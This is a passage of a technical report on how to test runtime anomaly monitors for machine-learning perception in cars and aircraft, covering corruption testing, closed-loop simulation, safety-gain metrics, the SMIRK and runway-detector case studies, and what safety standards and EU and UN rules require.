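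Altering existing test images is the injection method that takes the least work, because the correct answers stay the same and nobody has to label the images again. A corruption suite applies several types of damage at several levels of severity. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random (Gaussian) noise at three levels each, which turned 2,212 images into 33,180.

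Testing several levels of image degradation shows where the component starts to fail and whether the monitor reacts before that point. Testing only a severe level can be misleading, because a monitor may easily flag an almost unreadable image but miss the mild blur at which the first errors appear.

Artificial corruptions are simpler than real ones. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, only about 14% gets through from 100 metres. A filter that adds the same haze to every pixel will make near objects too hard to see or distant ones too easy. Suites also tend to apply one corruption at a time, whereas a wet night combines darkness, glare and drops on the lens. Altering only the image also leaves the other sensors' data unchanged. In the runway test, the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the monitor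 that checked it could not react to any of the corruptions.

### Breaking the sensors and the software

To test how a system responds to invalid inputs, engineers can replay a recorded drive and freeze the camera image, delay the lidar by half a second, delete some of its beams or replace a value with "not a number". They measure how long the system takes to detect the fault and how far the car travels in that time. These tests need a whole sequence because a frozen frame looks normal on its own.

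Injecting faults into the model itself is less useful. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, points out that a network can have several million weights. Corrupting one at random shows little about robustness, and there are too many combinations to test them all. He suggests using Monte Carlo dropout instead.

Fault injection covers only the faults that engineers think of. It can also miss faults with a common cause, such as heat, if engineers inject them one at a time.

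### Adding unusual objects

Novel objects are harder to inject into test data than blur. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most tests of novelty detection combine two image collections that have no classes in common, or leave some classes of one collection out of training. Neither method places the new object in a realistic position on a road, but pasting objects into street scenes does. However, if the tester adds a crate to the camera image and not to the lidar data, a monitor that compares the two sensors may raise an alarm over a mismatch that a real crate would not cause.

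A simulator can generate matching data for all the sensors. Staging anomalous driving scenarios in reality is often dangerous or infeasible, so Bogdoll simulated them to test a detector that combines camera and lidar data. However, simulated lidar or radar data can only be as realistic as the simulator's model of the sensor. In SMIRK's simulator, every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every other object had the signature of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues warn that more realistic signatures might have changed their results.

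Staging a scene with real objects or people, as in the car-park tests of the Connected Dependability Cage, avoids this problem. Such tests are slow, so there are few of them, and they usually take place at low speed in good weather.

### Letting the errors take their course

All the tests on recorded data are limited because the component's errors do not affect its later inputs. Suppose a perception error makes a car steer one degree to the right at 20 metres per second. After three seconds, the car is about a metre off course and its camera may be facing the verge. The recording still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so the component gets an easy image and appears to recover.

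In a closed-loop simulation, the component's output controls the simulated car, and the simulator computes the next image from the car's new position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that tests on recorded data cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. It also concludes that such tests should only supplement closed-loop results. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulation revealed several safety violations that tests on separate images had missed.

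Engineers can also test whether a monitor helps by running the same closed-loop scenario with and without it. Ferreira and colleagues describe such an experiment with a taxiing aircraft, where the monitoring system prevented every case in which the neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

Several recent driving tests use this approach. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) surrounded simulated cars with vehicles that made aggressive but physically plausible moves, and the cars' scores and completion rates dropped sharply. *WZPlanner* (2026) compared driving systems in 76 scenarios, most of them in roadworks. It ran each scenario on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night, for a total of 228 planned drives per system. A system with cameras and lidar had the highest average driving score, but SimLingo, which uses only cameras, completed the largest share of routes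 successfully. Developers should therefore decide which measure matters before they see the results.

*WZPlanner* also keeps the low score of any drive in which the car crashes, gets stuck or leaves its route, and repeats a drive only if the simulator itself breaks down. This is sensible because otherwise a developer could discard bad drives as technical faults and make the system look safer than it is.

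Simulators also have limitations. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates 800 real traffic situations at 15 intersections, the other road users follow their recorded paths even if the tested car gets in their way. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit by a vehicle whose driver would have slowed down in reality, or avoid a collision that would have happened. The images also look less realistic than camera footage. Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that nearly identical scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators, so the most important tests are worth repeating in another simulator, and some of them on a test track.

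### Three measures of a monitor's effect

A good score should reflect what happens after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. In their general form, S is a score for how safe the future is after a given output, and M is a score for how much of its task the vehicle completes:

safety gain = average of [S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)]

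residual hazard = average of [S(with a perfect model) − S(with monitor)]

availability cost = average of [M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)]

The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component. Engineers can rarely calculate the future exactly, so they usually simplify. If every wrong output is equally dangerous and every rejection makes the situation safe, the measures become shares of the n test inputs:

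safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures to compare monitors for a driving component. The simple version is easy to apply but leaves out any danger from the fallback. Suppose a component makes 20 errors in 1,000 frames, and a monitor rejects 15 of them along with 50 correct outputs. The simple safety gain is 1.5%. If each unnecessary stop is a tenth as harmful as an error, the 50 stops do as much harm as five errors, and the gain falls to 1%. If each stop is 40% as harmful, the gain is −0.5%, and the car would be safer without the monitor.

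Guerin and colleagues stress that the results apply only to the model and operating conditions tested. A monitor that works well with one detector may do badly with the next version, so developers have to repeat the test after retraining.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used the simple version to test their runway detector with three monitors in sequence. The first checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits for a normal approach. The second checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge detail. The detector, a small version of YOLOv5, then looks for the runway, and the third monitor, a box monitor, checks the detector's internal values. The team fitted the boxes only to correct detections.

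A test image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. Without monitors, 20.2% of the 2,212 images were errors. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how many of the rejected images were errors.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
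|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Approach limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Limits and image properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Limits and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Image properties and box monitor | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

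Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain of 9.7 points is not far below the 12.7 points their separate gains add up to.

But the monitors achieved this mainly by rejecting 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of all images on average. The detector was still wrong in 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the box monitor did much better than chance, with errors making up 38% of its rejections.

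This comparison slightly disadvantages the monitor that checks the approach limits. That monitor is meant to reject images from outside the ODD even when the detector is right, but the measures penalize every such rejection.

The team then repeated the test with corrupted images, leaving out the approach limits because the corruptions do not affect them. The table shows some of the results.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Image properties: residual hazard | Image properties: availability cost | Box monitor: residual hazard | Box monitor: availability cost |
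|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

Under mild noise, the image monitor left no residual hazard, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. The detector would have been right on about two-thirds of them. A monitor that rejected every image would also leave no residual hazard, so residual hazard alone is not enough to judge a monitor.

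Medium frosted blur, by contrast, almost doubled the detector's errors, but the image monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, barely more than the 19.1% it rejected without corruption. The blur evidently changed the four image properties too little to affect the monitor much. The box monitor could not fill this gap, and it let through 94% of the errors under severe noise.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such conditions are rare. But they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems, which is hard to dispute when the monitors reject four in ten uncorrupted images. The experiment evaluated each image separately and did not simulate a landing, so it cannot show whether the rejections come in long runs, how soon the aircraft would get a usable position again, or what the crew would do in the meantime.

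### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a component responds safely to at least 99% of anomalies of a certain kind. If the true rate were only 99%, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The developer can claim 99% with 95% confidence once this chance is 5% or less:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

| Success rate to show | Trials needed without a failure |
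|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each additional nine in the claimed success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many trials. Engineers can still show a 99% success rate after one failure, but they need more trials, 473 in total. If they repair the fault and rerun the same trials, the earlier successes no longer count as independent evidence, because the engineers have fitted the new version to those trials.

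Whether a 99.9% rate of correct responses is good enough depends on how often the anomaly occurs. If a car meets one every 1,000 kilometres, it will respond wrongly once every million kilometres on average. A fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would make about three errors a week.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but successive video frames are nearly identical, so their results tend to repeat. A standard correction for N frames in groups of m is

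effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For 3,000 frames from ten encounters with a correlation of 0.9, the effective number of trials is about 11. Eleven trials without a failure support a success rate of only 76%, while 3,000 independent trials without a failure would support 99.9%.

What counts as a trial also depends on the claim. The 2,212 runway images show only 79 runways, so a claim about new runways rests on 79 trials. Even if the detector had made no errors, these would support only the claim that it works on about 96% of new runways, provided that the 79 were a random sample.

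Test results apply only to the kinds of situation the testers sampled, so no number of trials covers anomalies that nobody has thought of. A component could pass 2,995 tests with fallen ladders, crates and tyres and still fail at the first overturned truck. Developers can, however, estimate how often new kinds of anomaly will appear. If a fleet records 1,000 anomalies and 20 of them are the only one of their kind, roughly 2% of future anomalies will be of kinds not yet recorded. This estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving and that the fleet detects its anomalies. It does not measure how the component will respond to the new ones.

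### SMIRK's results

Borg and colleagues generated all their images with a simulator. The training data included three people: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in a business suit. The final test used three others: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. It also included cubes and pyramids. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran this test on 208,884 images. The table shows the results within 80 metres.

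| | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made about two false detections per 1,000 images, twice as many as the requirement allows. The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid and brought the rate well below the limit. But it also rejected many real pedestrians, which added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car.

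The team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the limit on repeated misses. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

It is also unclear whether the autoencoder makes SMIRK safer. It added nine misses for every false detection it removed, so by this count the autoencoder is justified only if a false detection is at least nine times as harmful as a missed frame. Ghost braking may deserve more weight than a miss because the driver cannot prevent it. The balance also depends on how often a car meets each kind of object, and 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian, a far higher share than a car would encounter on a country road.

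The additional misses were also spread very unevenly. Misses rose from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman and from 54 to 2,600, or 3.8% of his images, for the construction worker. His increase made up 92% of the total. The autoencoder's training data contained no work clothes, so it probably treated them as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues list distant children and partly hidden people as SMIRK's weak points but do not mention the construction worker. The overall miss rate stayed within its limit, so checking the requirements did not reveal the problem.

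The team also tested the whole system in closed-loop simulation. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before it hit a pedestrian who had started 15 metres away. In the other, the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit a pedestrian who had run towards it from 20 metres away. Both tests counted as passed because the requirement was only to start braking. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. It also passed when the team varied the numerical values in each scenario by up to 10%.

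Only four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. If the autoencoder made SMIRK fail in 4% of encounters with him, SMIRK would still pass four tests in a row 85% of the time. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, 25 successes would support only the claim that SMIRK succeeds at least 89% of the time.

The autoencoder's design has two further weaknesses. Once it has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so one mistaken rejection can prevent braking. The team also had to switch the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell people from cylinders at that range. They had first given it the whole image, which worked for nightfall and heavy fog but not for single objects.

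Borg and colleagues acknowledge that SMIRK covers little of the real world. Its ODD is a simple country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The simulated scenes contained only what the team put there, so the detector learned what is not a pedestrian from an almost empty landscape and a few cylinders. Even this narrow system needed a safety case with 34 documents and data sets, and the team states that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

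## What do standards and regulators require?

SMIRK's developers chose the limits their system had to meet, and most standards let developers do the same. None of the standards, guidelines and laws below sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for an anomaly detector. They differ in what they require developers to do about outliers and anomalous inputs, and in whether those requirements can be enforced.

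### Guidance for any industry

The Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance is voluntary and covers all kinds of autonomous systems, from cars to medical software. Developers who follow it have to provide evidence that they have met each of its objectives, or justify treating an objective only briefly. For training data, it recommends identifying typical samples, outliers and rare situations and discussing them with experts in the application, in order to understand the data rather than to remove unusual samples.

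One objective is that "adverse effects arising from distribution shift are protected against", and another is that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". Distribution shift concerns the whole stream of inputs, while inconsistency concerns a single input. Suppose half of a training set shows snow, but the car drives in a city with five snowy days a year. The two distributions differ greatly, yet every snowy image the car records resembles its training images. Conversely, if left and right turns are equally common and a software fault reverses the sign of every steering angle, the values are wrong but their statistics stay the same.

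The guidance lists several responses to an inconsistent input. The system can reuse the last good value, substitute a fixed safe value, take a value from another subsystem or declare the output invalid. It can also replace the input with the closest one consistent with the training data. Most of these responses suit single measurements better than images. Reusing the last good image has the same effect as a frozen camera, and the training image closest to a picture of an overturned truck may show an empty road.

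The check for anomalous inputs has to be "suitably accurate", which may mean no missed anomalies, no false alarms or an acceptable balance of the two, depending on the application. For systems in service, the guidance covers recording data for investigations and controlling updates. It describes its objectives as not yet "proven through use".

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a more detailed voluntary method from the University of York that SMIRK's team used. Developers work through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the safety case. The template breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For example, the claim that a detector finds stop signs reliably might rest on the claims that its training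 data include fog and that independent people tested it. Data records and test reports would be the evidence.

The paper's worked example shows how developers can set numerical limits. They first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver. If they accepted one miss and expected the car to meet 200 signs over that distance, it could miss 0.5% of them. They then work out how many frames must contain a correct detection. In the example, the detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames.

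At ten frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate would produce a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The 1% limit is tolerable only because later software combines evidence from several frames. If developers apply the 95% limit to all signs together, a detector that missed one sign in 20 in every frame could still pass.

The example then replaces all three limits with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 under specified levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness. To justify this, Paterson and colleagues propose showing that a box inaccurate enough to break the precision limit also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. Safety requires the reverse, that any detector breaking the 1.2-metre limit also breaks the precision limit. Otherwise, a detector could pass while locating signs in the wrong places.

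AMLAS uses the same four data criteria as Hodge and colleagues: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the example, the dataset has too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so the developers satisfy the balance requirement by merging these signs into one class rather than adding images. Under AMLAS, people outside the development team should collect the verification data, which does not need to be balanced and should favour difficult but realistic cases.

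Once the system is in service, online monitoring checks whether the component meets its safety requirements and can switch to another component or operating mode. Offline monitoring checks for signs that the requirements are out of date. Clinical use of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The software could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue.

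### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a model misreads an overturned truck in a good camera image. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. They set their own acceptance criteria for risk and validation targets, such as a number of hours without a hazardous event. They must also keep looking for new hazards after a vehicle is on sale.

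ISO/PAS 8800, also voluntary, adds requirements for AI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises them for the British standards body BSI. Developers must look for shortcomings in their datasets that could violate a safety requirement, find the causes and specify countermeasures. If the component meets its requirements for only some inputs, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle. Every test of a component needs a pass/fail criterion, which the developer chooses.

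Hawkins applies the specification to the same stop-sign detector as in the AMLAS paper, which he co-wrote. Software that checks images before they reach the detector may reject those that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. In one test, the detector kept its precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level is a setting of the image filter, so developers would have to relate it to visibility in metres before comparing the result with the fog in their operational design domain (ODD).

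UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case but sets no pass mark for safety. Developers instead define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. If the case claims that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus less than once in ten million miles, the developer has to measure that rate in service and act if it is too high.

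UN Regulation No. 157 is binding in the countries that apply it, which include the EU's members and Japan but not the United States. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and it does contain numbers. A car limited to 60 km/h must detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if, among other conditions, the time left before impact exceeds

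v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, and at 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds. The regulation has no rules on outliers in training data, but manufacturers need a strategy for conditions that shorten the detection range, such as slowing down or handing over control. They must also monitor the cars in service and report critical incidents to the authorities. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, relies more on safety cases and audits.

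The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. If deaths occurred at random, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet this limit. The limit applies to the whole vehicle, so it does not show how good a perception monitor has to be.

### Aviation

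Airliners have a much stricter target, which Valentin and colleagues give as at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Using testing alone to show that an airliner meets it would require three billion flight hours without such a failure. If the world's roughly 40 million commercial flights a year last two hours on average, that is almost 40 years of all airline traffic. Aviation therefore relies on engineers to specify and understand every part of a system, which they cannot do in the same way for a neural network.

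The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for "Level 1 and 2" machine learning, in which the software assists a person or works with one. Developers define the component's operating conditions and check that the data represent them, much as Dario and colleagues did with their runway images. According to Valentin and colleagues, the guidance covers monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and internal "situation representation" during operation. The objectives for that representation are coded HF, for human factors, so it is partly the researchers' interpretation that they require inspecting a network's features.

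The guidance is not binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. These specifications also create no duties until the authorities adopt them. Unmanned Airspace reports that the consultation was to last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

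### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a law, but it affects most vehicles only indirectly. Its Article 10 covers data for high-risk systems, which include many safety components. As quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), the data must suit the system's purpose, represent its conditions of use well enough and be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Deleting every outlier might remove errors but would also make the data less complete. The wording sets no permitted error rate, and "to the best extent possible" leaves room to argue about how much checking is enough.

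According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this but are not required to. They must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the law sets no minimum accuracy. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

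These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards, without which companies had no agreed way to show compliance.

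The 2028 date matters most for medical devices, because the Act's requirements apply to them directly. The Commission can limit a requirement where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. Devices already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the authorities treated retraining as a significant design change, the exemption could discourage a manufacturer from retraining an old model to correct a known weakness.

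The Act puts cars, aircraft and trains on a separate list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to these products, and the requirements on data and robustness are not among them. For motor vehicles, the European Commission's *Article 109* page states that future technical rules must take those requirements "into account". The July 2026 regulation uses the same wording for aviation.

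That wording carries over the AI Act's requirements on data and robustness but not its separate articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. For industrial machinery, however, the European Union now requires the Commission to reflect those articles in new rules by August 2028. A camera on a factory robot may therefore be subject to more explicit monitoring duties under the Act than one on a car, though vehicle law has its own monitoring duties.

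### Should regulators set the thresholds?

The table compares the numbers that each instrument sets. None of them states how many anomalous inputs a developer must test.

| Instrument | Binding in December 2026? | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Critical Systems Club objectives | No | None |
| AMLAS | No | None, apart from examples |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No | The developer sets them |
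| UL 4600 | No | The developer sets them |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes, where countries apply it | Detection distance and reaction times |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Yes | An indicative death rate for the whole vehicle |
| EASA guidance and 2025 proposal | No | None for anomaly detectors |
| EU AI Act, data and robustness | Not yet | None, but providers must declare accuracy |

The best argument for letting developers set their own numerical limits is that the same detector error rate can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Falsely detecting a stop sign in 1% of frames may be harmless if the car checks several frames and a map before braking, but dangerous if it brakes immediately. The error rate also depends on which anomalies the test includes. PixOOD, for example, would meet a legal minimum of 90% average precision on one set of road images but not on another.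 Developers could also train a detector to pass a published test without improving its performance on anything else.

Words such as "appropriate" and "suitably accurate" give an inspector little to check. Developers who set their own pass mark can also change it, as SMIRK's team did when it judged repeated misses by a looser limit than the one in its written requirement. Anyone could notice this because the team published everything, which commercial developers rarely do. Without common limits, regulators mostly have to wait for failures on the road and then use recalls or suspensions.

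Regulation No. 157 shows that fixed limits can work for a narrow task, but they can still be badly chosen. If a driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study needed up to 26 seconds to take over. A manufacturer could meet the ten-second rule and still have cars that stop in traffic while their drivers are getting ready to take over.

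The National Academies' 2025 report helps explain why better numbers are hard to set. Machine-learning research mostly aims for good average performance, but safety engineering needs assurance about rare failures, and engineers lack established methods for getting that assurance from average performance. The report called for research to close this gap, including better ways to specify the data a component needs and to detect inputs unlike its training data. Until such methods exist, a required AUROC would look precise but imply little about crash risk.

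Limits on what the vehicle does are easier to defend. A regulator could require a car to stop for a school bus with flashing lights in 299 independent trials without a failure, which would support a success rate of 99%. The developer could still choose the sensors, the monitor and its threshold. Independent testers would need to vary the scenes and keep some secret so that developers could not train on them. Such tests cover only hazards that people have already thought of. The developer would still need a safety case for the rest, with monitoring in service to detect when its claims are wrong.
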